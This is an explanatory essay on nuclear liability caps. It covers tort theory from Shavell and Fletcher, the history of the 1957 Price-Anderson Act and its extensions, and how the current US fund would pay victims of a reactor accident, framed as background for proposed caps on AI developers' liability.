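# Liability caps and state backing for nuclear power, and what they would mean for AI developers

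## Liability, caps and nonreciprocal risk

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total that whoever causes harm must pay for one event. The best-known caps protect the operators of nuclear power stations. The United States has had one since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, and much of the world later adopted limits of its own. If a nuclear accident costs more than the limit, the people it harmed bear the excess, or taxpayers do if the government decides to step in. Some writers now propose similar arrangements for companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whose systems might also do more damage than any company could pay for. Judging these proposals requires a few ideas from accident law.

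### What liability is for

The law of accidents is part of tort law, which lets a person who has suffered a wrong sue whoever did it, usually for money, even if the two have never met. This is much of what makes tort law useful because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* points out, nobody could bargain in advance with everyone they might injure. A chemical plant can agree terms with its workers and customers, but not with every household downwind. Its liability to those households after an accident is called third-party liability, and almost all of the debate over nuclear caps concerns this kind of liability.

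Such liability compensates the victim and gives the injurer a reason to prevent harm by making it a cost of doing business. Scholars have argued for over a century about which of these is its purpose. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American jurist whose 1881 book *The Common Law* set off much of the argument, thought tort law was a failure as a way of compensating people, because lawsuits are expensive and victims collect only from wrongdoers who can afford to pay. Economists since then have mostly treated liability as a way to get the right amount of safety. Proponents of "corrective justice" reply that incentives alone cannot explain why this particular injurer should owe money to this particular victim, when a fine would deter just as well.

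Courts apply two main liability rules, which Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) defines in the standard way. Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require ("due care"). Negligence is the dominant rule, and strict liability covers a few especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

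In the simplest model, strict liability makes injurers no more careful than negligence does. Let x be what an injurer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society, x\*, is the one that minimizes x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the injurer pays both terms, and so picks x\*. Under negligence, suppose the courts also set due care at x\*. An injurer who spends x\* then owes nothing further, while one who spends less pays x + p(x)h, which is more than x\* if some risk remains at x\*. The injurer therefore picks x\* under this rule too.

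Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of the activity they allow to go on. Suppose a quarry spends $1,000 on precautions for each blast, which is the right amount, and still leaves its neighbours with an expected loss of $400 per blast. Under strict liability, the owner will blast only when a blast is worth more than $1,400. Under negligence, the owner has met the standard, pays nothing for the remaining $400, and will blast whenever it is worth more than $1,000. The owner will therefore blast too often, even though each blast is done with due care. Shavell shows that this excess grows with the harm that remains after due care, so the choice of rule matters most for activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully.

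American law has a test for identifying such activities. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law (text reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School), an activity is "abnormally dangerous", and so subject to strict liability, if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "of common usage". Economists tend to dislike the second condition, and Shavell (2024) calls it a serious policy mistake because it excludes every common dangerous activity from strict liability. George Fletcher's theory, discussed below, offers a non-economic reason for the condition.

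### The firm that cannot pay

All of this assumes that the injurer can pay for the damage. A firm worth $10 billion that does $100 billion of damage pays $10 billion and goes bankrupt, so its worth limits what it pays even if no legislature has capped its liability.

Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court awards against it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, applies the term to anyone whose assets fall short by any amount, so even a very large company can be judgment-proof if its accidents could cause losses greater than its assets. In one of his examples, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In another, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses just because it cannot lose more than its assets.

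In the model, the injurer's expected cost becomes x + p(x)y instead of x + p(x)h, where y is the injurer's wealth and is smaller than h. Suppose the $10 billion firm has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing the $100 billion accident, and a safety system would halve that chance. The system would reduce expected harm to society by $5 million a year, but the firm's expected payments by only $500,000. If the system costs $3 million a year, it is worth buying from society's point of view, but a firm that considers only its own costs won't buy it.

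Negligence does somewhat better here. Suppose the system costs $800,000 a year and the courts treat it as part of due care. A strictly liable firm still refuses to install it, because it would spend $800,000 to save $500,000. Under negligence, installing the system eliminates the firm's entire expected liability of $1 million a year, so the firm installs it. If the system cost $3 million a year, the firm would refuse under either rule. This illustrates Shavell's general result that as a firm's assets fall, its level of care falls steadily under strict liability, whereas under negligence it holds steady at first and then drops.

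One possible remedy is liability insurance, which pays for harm that the buyer does to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* distinguishes this third-party insurance from first-party insurance, such as health insurance. But the judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it, because nine-tenths of the premium on a $100 billion policy would pay for losses that the $10 billion firm was never going to bear. If a government makes the insurance compulsory, the firm faces the full expected harm through its premium, at least when it decides whether to run the plant at all. When it runs the plant, it takes more care if the insurer can check its precautions and price them, but may take less care than with no insurance if the insurer can't. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy. Fully covered, it might skip extra inspections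 that it would have paid for with its own $200 million at stake.

He considers other remedies (minimum asset requirements, safety regulation, liability for parent companies, prison), but none fully solves the problem. Regulation, for instance, can force a firm to take known precautions, but a firm that obeys every regulation still doesn't pay for the remaining risk.

Even without a statutory cap, a firm's payments are rarely unlimited, because a big enough accident would bankrupt it. A cap therefore reduces what the firm can pay only if it is lower than the firm's wealth. A $20 billion cap makes no difference to a firm with $10 billion, but a $4 billion cap lets the same firm survive an accident that would otherwise have bankrupted it, and leaves its owners with $6 billion. A cap also stays the same as the firm grows. Without one, a company that goes from $10 billion to $200 billion has twenty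 times as much to lose, and more reason to be careful.

### Caps, indemnities and promises

People often speak of "nuclear liability protection" as one thing. It can contain at least three, and they have different losers.

A liability cap limits the damages a firm owes. The state can also give the firm an indemnity, which is a promise to pay damages that the firm owes. An indemnity can apply entirely below the cap, so that the firm is legally liable up to the limit but the state pays part of the bill. Separately, the state can promise to pay victims for losses above the cap, where the firm owes nothing.

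Take the same firm, with $10 billion, and the same accident, with $100 billion of damage.

| Arrangement | Firm pays | State pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special law | $10 billion | nothing | $90 billion |
| Cap at $4 billion | $4 billion | nothing | $96 billion |
| Cap at $4 billion; state indemnity for all but the first $1 billion of it | $1 billion | $3 billion | $96 billion |
| Cap at $4 billion; state promise to pay everything above it | $4 billion | $96 billion | nothing |

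With the cap alone, victims receive $6 billion less and the firm's owners keep that money. Adding the indemnity in this example saves the firm $3 billion at taxpayers' expense and gives victims nothing more. An indemnity can help victims when the firm could not have paid its full share. For example, if the cap is $30 billion and the firm has only $10 billion, a state indemnity for the other $20 billion lets victims collect $30 billion instead of $10 billion. Victims are fully compensated only with the promise to pay damages above the cap, which comes at enormous public expense, and they will bear some of that expense as taxpayers.

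Both the industry and its legal commentators distinguish between these pieces. Brown (2021), writing for a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, said private firms would be extremely reluctant to take on the department's nuclear work without "indemnification and limitation on liability". Dobbins, in a law-review article on the Price-Anderson Act, discusses claims above the liability limit and the "promise of congressional action" under their own headings, separate from the cap. A promise to act is weaker than a promise to pay. Victims have a claim to the excess only if the government has bound itself to cover it. If people merely expect it to do so, the second row of the table may turn out to be the accurate one.

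### Fletcher's theory

Deciding whether victims have a *right* to compensation requires a theory of when putting others at risk obliges someone to compensate them. The theory that bears most directly on caps comes from the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972). *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* argues that victims have a right to recover for injuries from nonreciprocal risks, which are "greater in degree and different in order" from the risks that the victim imposes in return.

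His simplest example is an aeroplane. A pilot flying over a row of houses endangers the people below, who do not endanger the pilot in return. If the plane comes down on a house, the owner should therefore recover damages without having to prove that anyone was careless. Two planes sharing the same airspace endanger each other to about the same degree, so the risks offset, and a pilot who is hit must show that the other flew negligently. When he wrote, American law made the same distinction, applying strict liability to damage on the ground and negligence to collisions in the air.

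The older and more famous example is *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided by the House of Lords in 1868. Two mill owners had a reservoir built on land above disused mine workings. Nobody seems to have known of the old shafts until the work began. The engineer and contractor noticed them but did not take proper care; the mill owners took no part in the work and knew of no weakness. The water broke through the shafts and flooded Fletcher's neighbouring coal mine. The Lords held the mill owners liable anyway. Lord Cairns reasoned that they had put their land to a "non-natural use" at their own peril. Lord Cranworth added that a person who accumulates something dangerous on his land is responsible for its escape "however careful he may have been".

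Fletcher agreed with the result but thought the reasons inadequate. Many things will do mischief if they escape, including water in a household pipe and oil in a furnace tank, and no court would impose strict liability for all of them. He thought strict liability was justified because the reservoir exposed the miners to a danger unlike any they were used to or imposed on others. If the same reservoir were in textile country, among mills with their own dams and reservoirs, he thought the case should come out the other way. Each owner there would threaten the others with flooding, so strict liability would only replace the risk of being flooded with the risk of being sued.

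He also uses this to explain the "common usage" condition that Shavell objects to. If few people take part in an activity, it is likely to impose risks that others don't impose in return. Keeping a dog is common, and most households have pets, children or friends who create some small danger to the neighbors, so these risks cancel out. Keeping an unruly horse in the city creates a risk beyond these. He treats negligence as the same idea on a smaller scale, since ordinary drivers impose about equal risks on each other and a careless driver imposes more. He bases this account on a principle modeled on John Rawls's principle of equal liberty, which is that everyone has a right to as much security from harm as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People must put up with the background risks that they all create together, but they are owed damages for harm from risks beyond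 those.

Fletcher says that the benefits of a risky activity are irrelevant to the victim's right to compensation. He contrasts his view, the "paradigm of reciprocity", with a rival "paradigm of reasonableness", under which a court weighs the costs and benefits of a risk and denies compensation if the benefits outweigh the costs. His example is a streetcar company whose cars occasionally jump the tracks. Better rails would mean much higher fares, so on a utilitarian view it is preferable to accept a few accidents. Fletcher grants that this may be true, but asks why the passengers should prosper at the expense of whoever the streetcar hits.

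Fletcher's general approach is still to permit useful activities and charge them for the harm they cause. He discusses at length a 1910 Minnesota case in which a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm, and the ship battered the dock. The court found that the captain had acted reasonably but still made the shipowner pay the $500 of damage. Fletcher writes that tort law protects individuals by "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities".

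The most important part of Fletcher's theory for caps is that it separates two questions which the reasonableness approach combines: whether the victim is entitled to recover, and whether this defendant should pay. The first depends only on the risks that the two parties imposed on each other. The second depends on whether the defendant has an excuse, and Fletcher recognises two, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In one of his cases, a New York cab driver with a gunman on the running board leapt from the moving cab near a crowd of pedestrians. He put them in danger, but the court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay at the wheel. A person hurt by the cab would get no payment from the driver. But Fletcher insists that the victim still has a right to recover, even though the excuse makes it unenforceable against that driver, and he suggests that such victims might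 have a claim to priority under a scheme of social insurance. A *justification*, by contrast, is a claim that the risk was worth running, which means that the defendant had a right to run it and the victim has no claim on anybody.

Fletcher conceded that the theory is weak at deciding when two risks are of the same kind, a question he said takes judgment and relies on metaphor. The risks of keeping a dog and keeping a cat presumably offset each other. It is less clear whether the same holds for driving a car and riding a bicycle, or for playing baseball in the street and hunting quail in the woods behind the house. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled that economically minded scholars had attacked the theory's coherence from the start. Even an admirer, Hurd (2003), in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, ultimately found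 it conceptually incoherent. The easy cases matter more here than the hard ones, provided that a reactor is an easy case.

### A reactor and its neighbours

Nuclear power seems to impose a nonreciprocal risk. A plant could make people who live nearby abandon their homes or lose everything they have, and nothing those people do puts the plant's owners in similar danger. The danger is also of a different order from the everyday risks of pets, cars and barbecues, because radiation can make a whole district unusable. Two reactors owned by different companies on adjoining sites might impose reciprocal risks on each other, as two planes flying close together do, but the risk to a nearby town would still be nonreciprocal.

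A court once made findings on much of this. People living near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas had challenged the federal cap, and the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the trial court's 1977 ruling lists what the judge thought they faced: small releases of radiation, much warmer local water, a continual threat of losing their property, and possibly a core melt. The judge also found a real probability of an accident whose damage would exceed the cap, then $560 million. (The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on the law a year later.)

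A defender of the plant might reply that the neighbours use its electricity. On Fletcher's theory that is irrelevant, because people waive their right to compensation by imposing similar risks on others, and switching on a light imposes no risk on the power company. A better reply is that serious reactor accidents are rare. If "degree" means expected harm (the probability times the damage), a well-run plant might pose less risk to its neighbours than traffic does. Fletcher never says how to measure degree, so his text doesn't quite rule this out. But he compares the risk the plant imposes on the neighbours with the risk they impose on the plant, and the second is close to zero however the first is measured. The defender would therefore have to show that the plant's risk is small enough to count as part of the ordinary background of living near other people, which is hard to reconcile with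 damage on the scale that the trial court had in mind.

A company that builds a reactor also seems to have no excuse. Fletcher remarks that people who take up blasting or crop dusting usually do so voluntarily and know the characteristic risks, and the same is true of the company. Nuclear law is largely consistent with this reasoning. According to *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, most national laws and treaties make the operator strictly liable, so victims need not prove fault. But the principles listed in the guide also include a limit on liability in amount and in time.

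A limit of that kind fits neither of Fletcher's categories very well. It is not an excuse, because it doesn't depend on compulsion or ignorance and applies even to an operator who had every chance to prevent the accident. It resembles a justification if its purpose is to encourage a useful industry, but a justification would remove the whole claim, and the cap removes only the part above the limit. One victim can collect in full while another with the same losses from the same accident cannot because the money has run out, even though the risk each imposed on the plant is no different.

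Fletcher considered, in a footnote, what to do if paying compensation would have an undesirable economic effect on the injurer. He answered that the just solution would be to subsidise the injurer or set up a public scheme to pay the victims, rather than deny compensation. By that standard, the last row of the table is acceptable and the second row is not. When a victim's loss exceeds the fixed sum the operator must pay, does the state owe the victim the remainder, or does the right to it lapse?

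## Why Congress capped nuclear liability in 1957

In the decade before 1957, the US Congress first reserved nuclear power for the government, then opened it to private companies, and then found that nobody would fully insure them. In 1956 the federal nuclear agency proposed that the government pay victims for all damage beyond what insurance covered. Congress instead capped total claims from a single accident at $560 million in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

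### From state monopoly to private reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb programme to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and barred private companies from owning reactors or nuclear fuel. In 1954, Congress let companies build and run reactors under an AEC licence. *Nuclear Power* (Green, 1973) gives several reasons for the change: Britain and the Soviet Union had already learned the supposed nuclear secrets, utilities were asking to invest their own money, and it seemed odd to leave a promising industry as an "island of socialism".

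Green helped draft the 1954 Act as an AEC lawyer. He recalls an understanding, at least a tacit one, that nobody would bring up accident liability until the bill had passed, for fear of alarming the public. The Act left the companies fully liable, and those that leased fuel from the government had to reimburse it for any claims it faced. Industry executives met to discuss their liability within weeks of the signing.

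Nuclear companies would normally have bought insurance. But insurers had no record of reactor accidents to base a price on, and they had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million of cover per plant. *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a chapter of George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker's history of early nuclear regulation, describes how insurers formed pools in which each took a small share of the same risk. By May 1956 the pools expected to offer $60 million to $65 million per plant.

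The reactor companies told Congress that the available insurance was far too little. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation, held a closed seminar in March 1956 and public hearings that May. Willis Gale, chairman of the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, saw no "sound basis on which we can risk our solvency" on the chance of a catastrophe, however remote. His company had found no expert willing to say the hazard could be ignored. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse, one of the two main reactor suppliers, said the company could not risk its financial stability for "a relatively small project". He added that "a great enough fool aided by a great enough conspiracy of circumstances" might cause an accident bigger than the available insurance. General Electric, the other main supplier, told the committee in 1957 that it would leave the business unless Congress acted.

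As Green points out, these witnesses had to describe a risk extraordinary enough to justify an extraordinary law, but the more convincingly they did so, the more they might frighten the public away from nuclear power. So they mostly avoided numbers. The committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, and a witness for the insurers established that each had seen a private damage estimate that he was not free to reveal. Anderson did say that it came to $5 billion, and called it "a composite of a hundred guesses".

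### How the limit came to be $560 million

Under the AEC's bill, the government would have paid all liability above the private insurance, with no ceiling. AEC staff argued that any ceiling would be arbitrary, might leave victims without full compensation, and could invite a constitutional challenge. A rival bill from Congressman Sterling Cole would have capped liability at twice what the plant cost to build.

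Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, wanted a fixed sum. Mazuzan and Walker report that his staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Anderson doubted that Congress would pass "a blank check" and thought a definite number would reassure members who worried about the budget. The insurers' $60 million brought the total to $560 million.

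Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, testified to the committee that if a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat released all its radioactive waste, property damage might reach $200 million. Anderson concluded from this that $500 million of government money was plenty. A month later, the AEC sent revised figures based on electrical output, since engineers often rate power stations that way. It took electrical output to be a quarter of the heat, so a station with 100 megawatts of electrical output might do up to $600 million of damage, and one with 200 megawatts up to $900 million. Commonwealth Edison's planned Dresden plant was to produce 200 megawatts, and Consolidated Edison's Indian Point plant 265. The AEC's worst-case figures therefore exceeded the proposed limit for both plants more than a year before the Act became law, but the committee left the limit unchanged.

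In 1957 the AEC published a much fuller study by its Brookhaven National Laboratory, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. It contains calculations of the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the researchers placed this imaginary reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city and estimated the harm to people and property from the radioactive material that escaped.

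In the study's worst case, 3,400 people would have died, 43,000 would have been injured, and property damage would have reached $7 billion, mostly from long-term contamination of land. The researchers judged a catastrophe extremely unlikely, and Green notes that knowledgeable experts did not find the required combination of circumstances credible, so the $7 billion is an upper bound rather than a forecast. The $560 million fund would have paid for 8% of that property damage, and the injured and the families of the dead would have had to claim from the same fund.

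Congress passed the Act anyway, the House by voice vote and the Senate without debate. When the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, it found that Congress had treated $560 million as a "starting point" and had never assumed it would be enough. According to the Court, Congress considered a larger accident very improbable and thought it would probably vote more money if one happened. Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee, said in 1974 that "we set an arbitrary figure, because it seemed to be practical at that time".

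The finished law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957), required a plant with at least 100 megawatts of electrical output to carry all the private insurance it could get. The government indemnified the operator, and anyone else liable for the accident, for the next $500 million. Nobody owed anything beyond the sum of the two, and the operator never had to pay for harm to the public from its own assets. It paid insurance premiums and an annual government fee of $30 per thousand kilowatts of heat, but nothing for the cap. The reactor in the Brookhaven study would have paid $15,000 a year for $500 million of cover, which is a fair price only if the chance of the government having to pay in full was about 1 in 33,000 a year.

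### A temporary law that lasted

Congress meant the arrangement to be temporary. It covered only plants licensed before August 1967. The committee hoped that by then engineers would have solved the problems of reactor safety and insurers would have enough experience to take over. Congress has since extended it several times, and it now runs to the end of 2065.

Congress first extended the act in 1965, for ten years. The extension also reduced the government's indemnity by a dollar for every dollar of private insurance above $60 million. When insurers raised their offer to $74 million, taxpayers' exposure therefore fell, but the total available to victims did not rise. The AEC had asked Brookhaven to update its 1957 study for the extension but did not publish the results. The AEC's chairman wrote to the committee that damage "would not be less" than in the earlier study and might be substantially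 more, because reactors had become larger. *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, from the Environment & Society Portal, gives the updated figures as 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of property damage.

In 1966 Congress made a change that helped victims more. Until then they could collect only if state law made someone liable, and most states still required proof of negligence, even though a serious accident might well destroy the evidence. Congress had the companies waive their defences, including the defence that they had not been at fault. This was in effect strict liability, but the committee chose not to call it that, partly because a special rule for nuclear power might stimulate "public apprehension". The industry also preferred waivers, which probably cost the companies little, since insurers and the government would pay any resulting damages. The waivers applied only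 to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the AEC alone could decide whether an accident was one.

In 1975 Congress began to replace federal money with the industry's own. If damage exceeded the private insurance, every reactor owner in the country would have to pay a retrospective premium of up to $5 million per reactor. In *H.R. 8631*, a White House memo to President Ford, Cannon (1975) described this as a "gradual transfer of indemnification from Government to private sources". Congress also promised for the first time to review any accident whose damage exceeded the liability limit and take whatever action it thought necessary, but it did not commit to paying for the excess damage.

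The limit stayed at $560 million until private money (insurance plus retrospective premiums) exceeded that amount, after which it would rise automatically. With $140 million of insurance and $5 million in premiums from each reactor, private money would reach $560 million with 84 reactors. The table combines figures from Green, the Supreme Court and Brown's *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (2021).

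| Date | Private money | Federal indemnity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1966 | $74 million | $486 million | $560 million |
| 1972 | $95 million | $465 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $455 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| Just before the 1988 amendments | about $715 million | none | about $715 million |
| After the 1988 amendments | about $7.3 billion | none | about $7.3 billion |

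For two decades, Congress used the growth in private money to reduce taxpayers' share of the victims' fund and kept the fund the same size. Consumer prices more than doubled between 1957 and 1978, so the fund shrank in real terms. Congress did not raise the limit substantially until 1988, when it increased the limit roughly tenfold and provided for it to rise with inflation.

The later extensions changed less for reactors. In 2005, Congress extended the law through 2025, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's licensing work. In March 2024, a spending package extended it by 40 years, to 2065. *Spending package would extend nuclear insurance backstop* (Picon, 2024) quoted the extension's supporters in the Senate as saying that the Act had provided "the necessary certainty" for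 nuclear power to expand. In 1957, the committee had expected experience to provide that certainty.

### Could the industry have existed without it?

The trial court in the Duke Power case found a "substantial likelihood" that the company would be unable to finish and run its two nuclear plants without the Price-Anderson Act. The Supreme Court let this finding stand, but only because appeal courts accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. The finding rested largely on what company officials had told Congress in 1956, 1957 and 1975. Those officials wanted the liability protection and risked nothing by threatening to leave the industry without it.

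Other evidence is more mixed. When the AEC asked companies for their views in 1955, General Electric and Commonwealth Edison wanted legislation, but Westinghouse, Detroit Edison and Consolidated Edison were uncertain and willing to wait for more study. By March 1956, Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but not fuel it until someone solved the insurance problem. A panel appointed by the Joint Committee reported in January 1956 that a lack of insurance would not delay any substantial private activity for at least two to three years. It called a federal insurance programme a "threat to private atomic enterprise, not a benefit". Two decades later, Duke Power's executive vice president testified that he would recommend going ahead even without the Act, but he was unsure whether suppliers would still sell to him, since several had said they would not.

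The suppliers' threats are easier to believe. Reactors were a small part of Westinghouse's business, but claims from one accident could have reached all of its assets. This is the reverse of the judgment-proof problem, because a rich firm that enters a small new market puts everything it already owns at risk. Yet Green observes that many of the same companies readily took on very hazardous government work without comparable protection. He suspects that they asked for more protection for nuclear power because they could get it. The government had committed to developing nuclear power quickly through private companies, so it could not easily let them withdraw.

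Because of a lapse in the law, the Department of Energy could not offer Price-Anderson cover in new contracts from August 1987 to August 1988. Brown reports that the University of California still signed new contracts to run three national laboratories and two other contractors also renewed, but General Electric turned down a project. This is weak evidence of whether companies would do nuclear work without the cover, because the university had a different federal indemnity and none of these contracts was for a commercial power station.

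If the threats were real and Congress had refused, public ownership would have been the most developed alternative. In 1956 Holifield and Senator Albert Gore proposed that the AEC build several full-sized power reactors itself, at isolated government sites. Holifield argued that if the risks were negligible, the government had no reason to assume them, and if they were substantial, reactors should stay away from cities until experience had shown them to be safe. The Senate passed the bill, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191, and President Eisenhower said he would have vetoed it. The Democrats then let the first Price-Anderson bill die too, so the Act did not pass until 1957.

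Government reactors at remote sites would have endangered fewer people, but accident victims would not necessarily have received better compensation. An insurance lawyer told the 1956 hearings that people near the AEC's existing plants were "inadequately protected", because anyone suing the government had to overcome legal defences that a private company did not have. After ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City in 1947, the Supreme Court held that the government was not liable, and the victims waited until 1955 for Congress to pass a relief act.

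Private insurance would have been enough for smaller reactors. Libby put the worst property damage from a reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat at $24 million, well under the $60 million that private insurers offered. Green sees some merit in letting insurers set the pace, with reactors growing only once insurers had enough experience to cover the larger size. Progress would have been slow, since private insurance reached only $140 million by 1978, although insurers might have expanded faster if the government had not been supplying the rest of the coverage so cheaply. Many in Congress were unwilling to wait because they believed the United States was in a race with Britain and the Soviet Union.

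The testimony reasonably supports the claim that private companies would not have built large reactors near cities, on the timetable Congress wanted, without some public protection. Its support for the cap is much weaker. At the March 1956 seminar the utilities and suppliers had asked for complete indemnification, and the AEC's bill would have come close to providing it, though an early version excluded gross negligence. The companies would have been safe from ruin, and the government would have paid victims whatever they were legally owed. A cap became necessary only when the committee limited the government's share to $500 million, which would have left the companies liable again for damages above $560 million. The committee protected them by cancelling victims' claims above that amount. Anderson objected that the more generous plan would not get past members who were worried about the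 budget.

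## How the American system pays, layer by layer

If a large American reactor melted down and contaminated a nearby town today, the plant's insurers would pay victims first. The owners of every large reactor in the country would then pay until the money ran out. In 1957, most of the money would have come from the federal government.

### Making the claim

The family can claim for more than the house. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act covers liability for injury, illness, death and property loss, whether from an accident or a precautionary evacuation. So if officials tell the family to leave, it can recover reasonable living expenses even if no radiation reaches the house.

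What the family has to prove depends on how serious the accident is. According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), the Act supplements the tort law of the state where the accident happens. If that law requires proof of negligence, the family would ordinarily have to provide it. But if the release is severe enough to count as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies must waive most of their defences, and the family has to show only that it suffered a loss and that the accident caused it.

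It is easy to show that a release contaminated a house, but much harder to show that it caused a cancer that appeared fifteen years later, since cancer has many other causes. The waiver doesn't help with this, and it doesn't help people hurt by a smaller release, who still depend on state law. Fletcher's theory gives no reason to treat them differently, because the reactor exposed them to the same nonreciprocal risk as everyone else in the neighbourhood.

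A federal court can hear the family's lawsuit wherever they file it. Before 1988, this federal jurisdiction covered only extraordinary nuclear occurrences. Congress then extended it to every nuclear accident, so a defendant sued in state court can now have the case moved to federal court. Bringing the cases together matters when the fund is limited, because if dozens of courts made awards separately, the first people to win might empty the fund before the others got to trial.

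Suing a supplier as well would not bring the family any more money. If a faulty valve caused the meltdown, its manufacturer might well be liable under state law, but the Act indemnifies anyone liable for the accident, so the family would be paid from the same fund and under the same limit. The manufacturer would contribute nothing, even if it were worth $50 billion. Westinghouse and General Electric wanted this protection in the 1950s. Because victims lose access to the suppliers' wealth as well as the operator's, the cap can cost them more than the operator's wealth alone would suggest.

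Broad as this protection is, some of the people who finance reactors want more. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Japan's part in a plan to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama was in trouble because Japanese lenders feared they would be liable for a meltdown (reposted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal*, 2026). American officials had assured them only orally that they would not be, and getting this in writing could take months or years.

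### Two layers of private money

The plant's own insurance pays first. Each site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers currently sell, no matter how many reactors it has. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies. The pool charged an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. Owners must also carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to stabilise and decontaminate the plant, but this does not cover damage to neighbours.

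If claims exceed $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors pay retrospective premiums. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme. Of these, 94 are operating and one, San Onofre 1 in California, has closed but still takes part. In a $1 billion accident, the insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would pay the rest, about $5.3 million for each reactor.

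An owner can owe at most $158.0 million per reactor for one accident. If a court finds that claims may exceed the whole fund, owners also pay a surcharge of up to 5%, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million. The fund therefore comes to

$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

The company that caused the accident pays the same premium per reactor as everyone else. If it owns one reactor, its premium is about 1% of the fund, though it also loses the plant. So reactor owners impose roughly equal financial risks on each other.

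The cap rises and falls with the number of reactors, because each one adds to the fund. In 2018 the scheme covered 102 reactors and owners owed up to $121.3 million for each before the surcharge, which gave a total of about $13.4 billion (Congressional Research Service 2018). There are fewer reactors now, but inflation adjustments have raised the premium by 30%, which more than makes up for the loss. Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that owners plan to restart three closed reactors within four years. If all three join the scheme, the fund will grow to about $16.8 billion at present rates. Ten closures would shrink it by $1.7 billion but would not reduce the damage from an accident at one of the remaining plants.

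The amounts had not changed as of 13 August 2026, according to *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (eCFR, 2026), part of the government's online code of regulations. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended these rules to reactors licensed under a new procedure, without changing the amounts. The law requires an inflation adjustment every five years. The last was in 2023, so the next is due in 2028.

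The $16.3 billion would also arrive slowly. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year for one accident. At that rate, an owner would need more than six years to pay the full $158.0 million per reactor, even without the surcharge. Across all 95 reactors, the limit comes to about $2.3 billion a year. It protects owners from a sudden bill that some of them might be unable to pay, particularly those with many reactors. Even with the limit, a company with twenty reactors could owe $494 million a year for an accident at another company's plant. But the delay hurts victims, who may need somewhere to live long before the owners finish paying.

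Each owner must show every year that it could pay its retrospective premiums, for example with a letter of credit or with accounts showing enough cash. If it still defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a lien, or legal claim, on everything the owner has. The NRC can also suspend the plant's licence if the owner is able to repay but refuses. Federal money can therefore cover unpaid premiums, but as a loan. This could matter after a very bad accident. If regulators shut other reactors as a precaution, their owners would owe premiums while earning nothing from those plants.

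### A $100 billion accident

If the meltdown did $100 billion of damage, the fund would cover about 16% of it. If a court divided the money in proportion to people's losses, the family with the $400,000 house would receive about $65,000. If the insurance and the first round of premiums were both paid in the first year, the family would get about $11,400 that year, about $9,400 in each of the next five years, and a smaller final payment in the seventh.

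The court might divide the money differently. Once payments exceed 15% of the fund, or about $2.4 billion, a federal district court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the claims before any more money is paid. In this example, payments would pass that threshold during the first year. A judge might put medical care ahead of houses, or hold money back for people who fall ill later, and then the family would receive less or wait longer.

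That leaves about $84 billion, which the owners, suppliers and insurers don't owe. Victims have only a promise that Congress made in 1975, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes as a commitment "to determine whether additional disaster relief is required". Congress could meet that commitment by deciding that no relief is required. The Act sets out special procedures for approving payments above the limit but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, does not specify where the money would come from.

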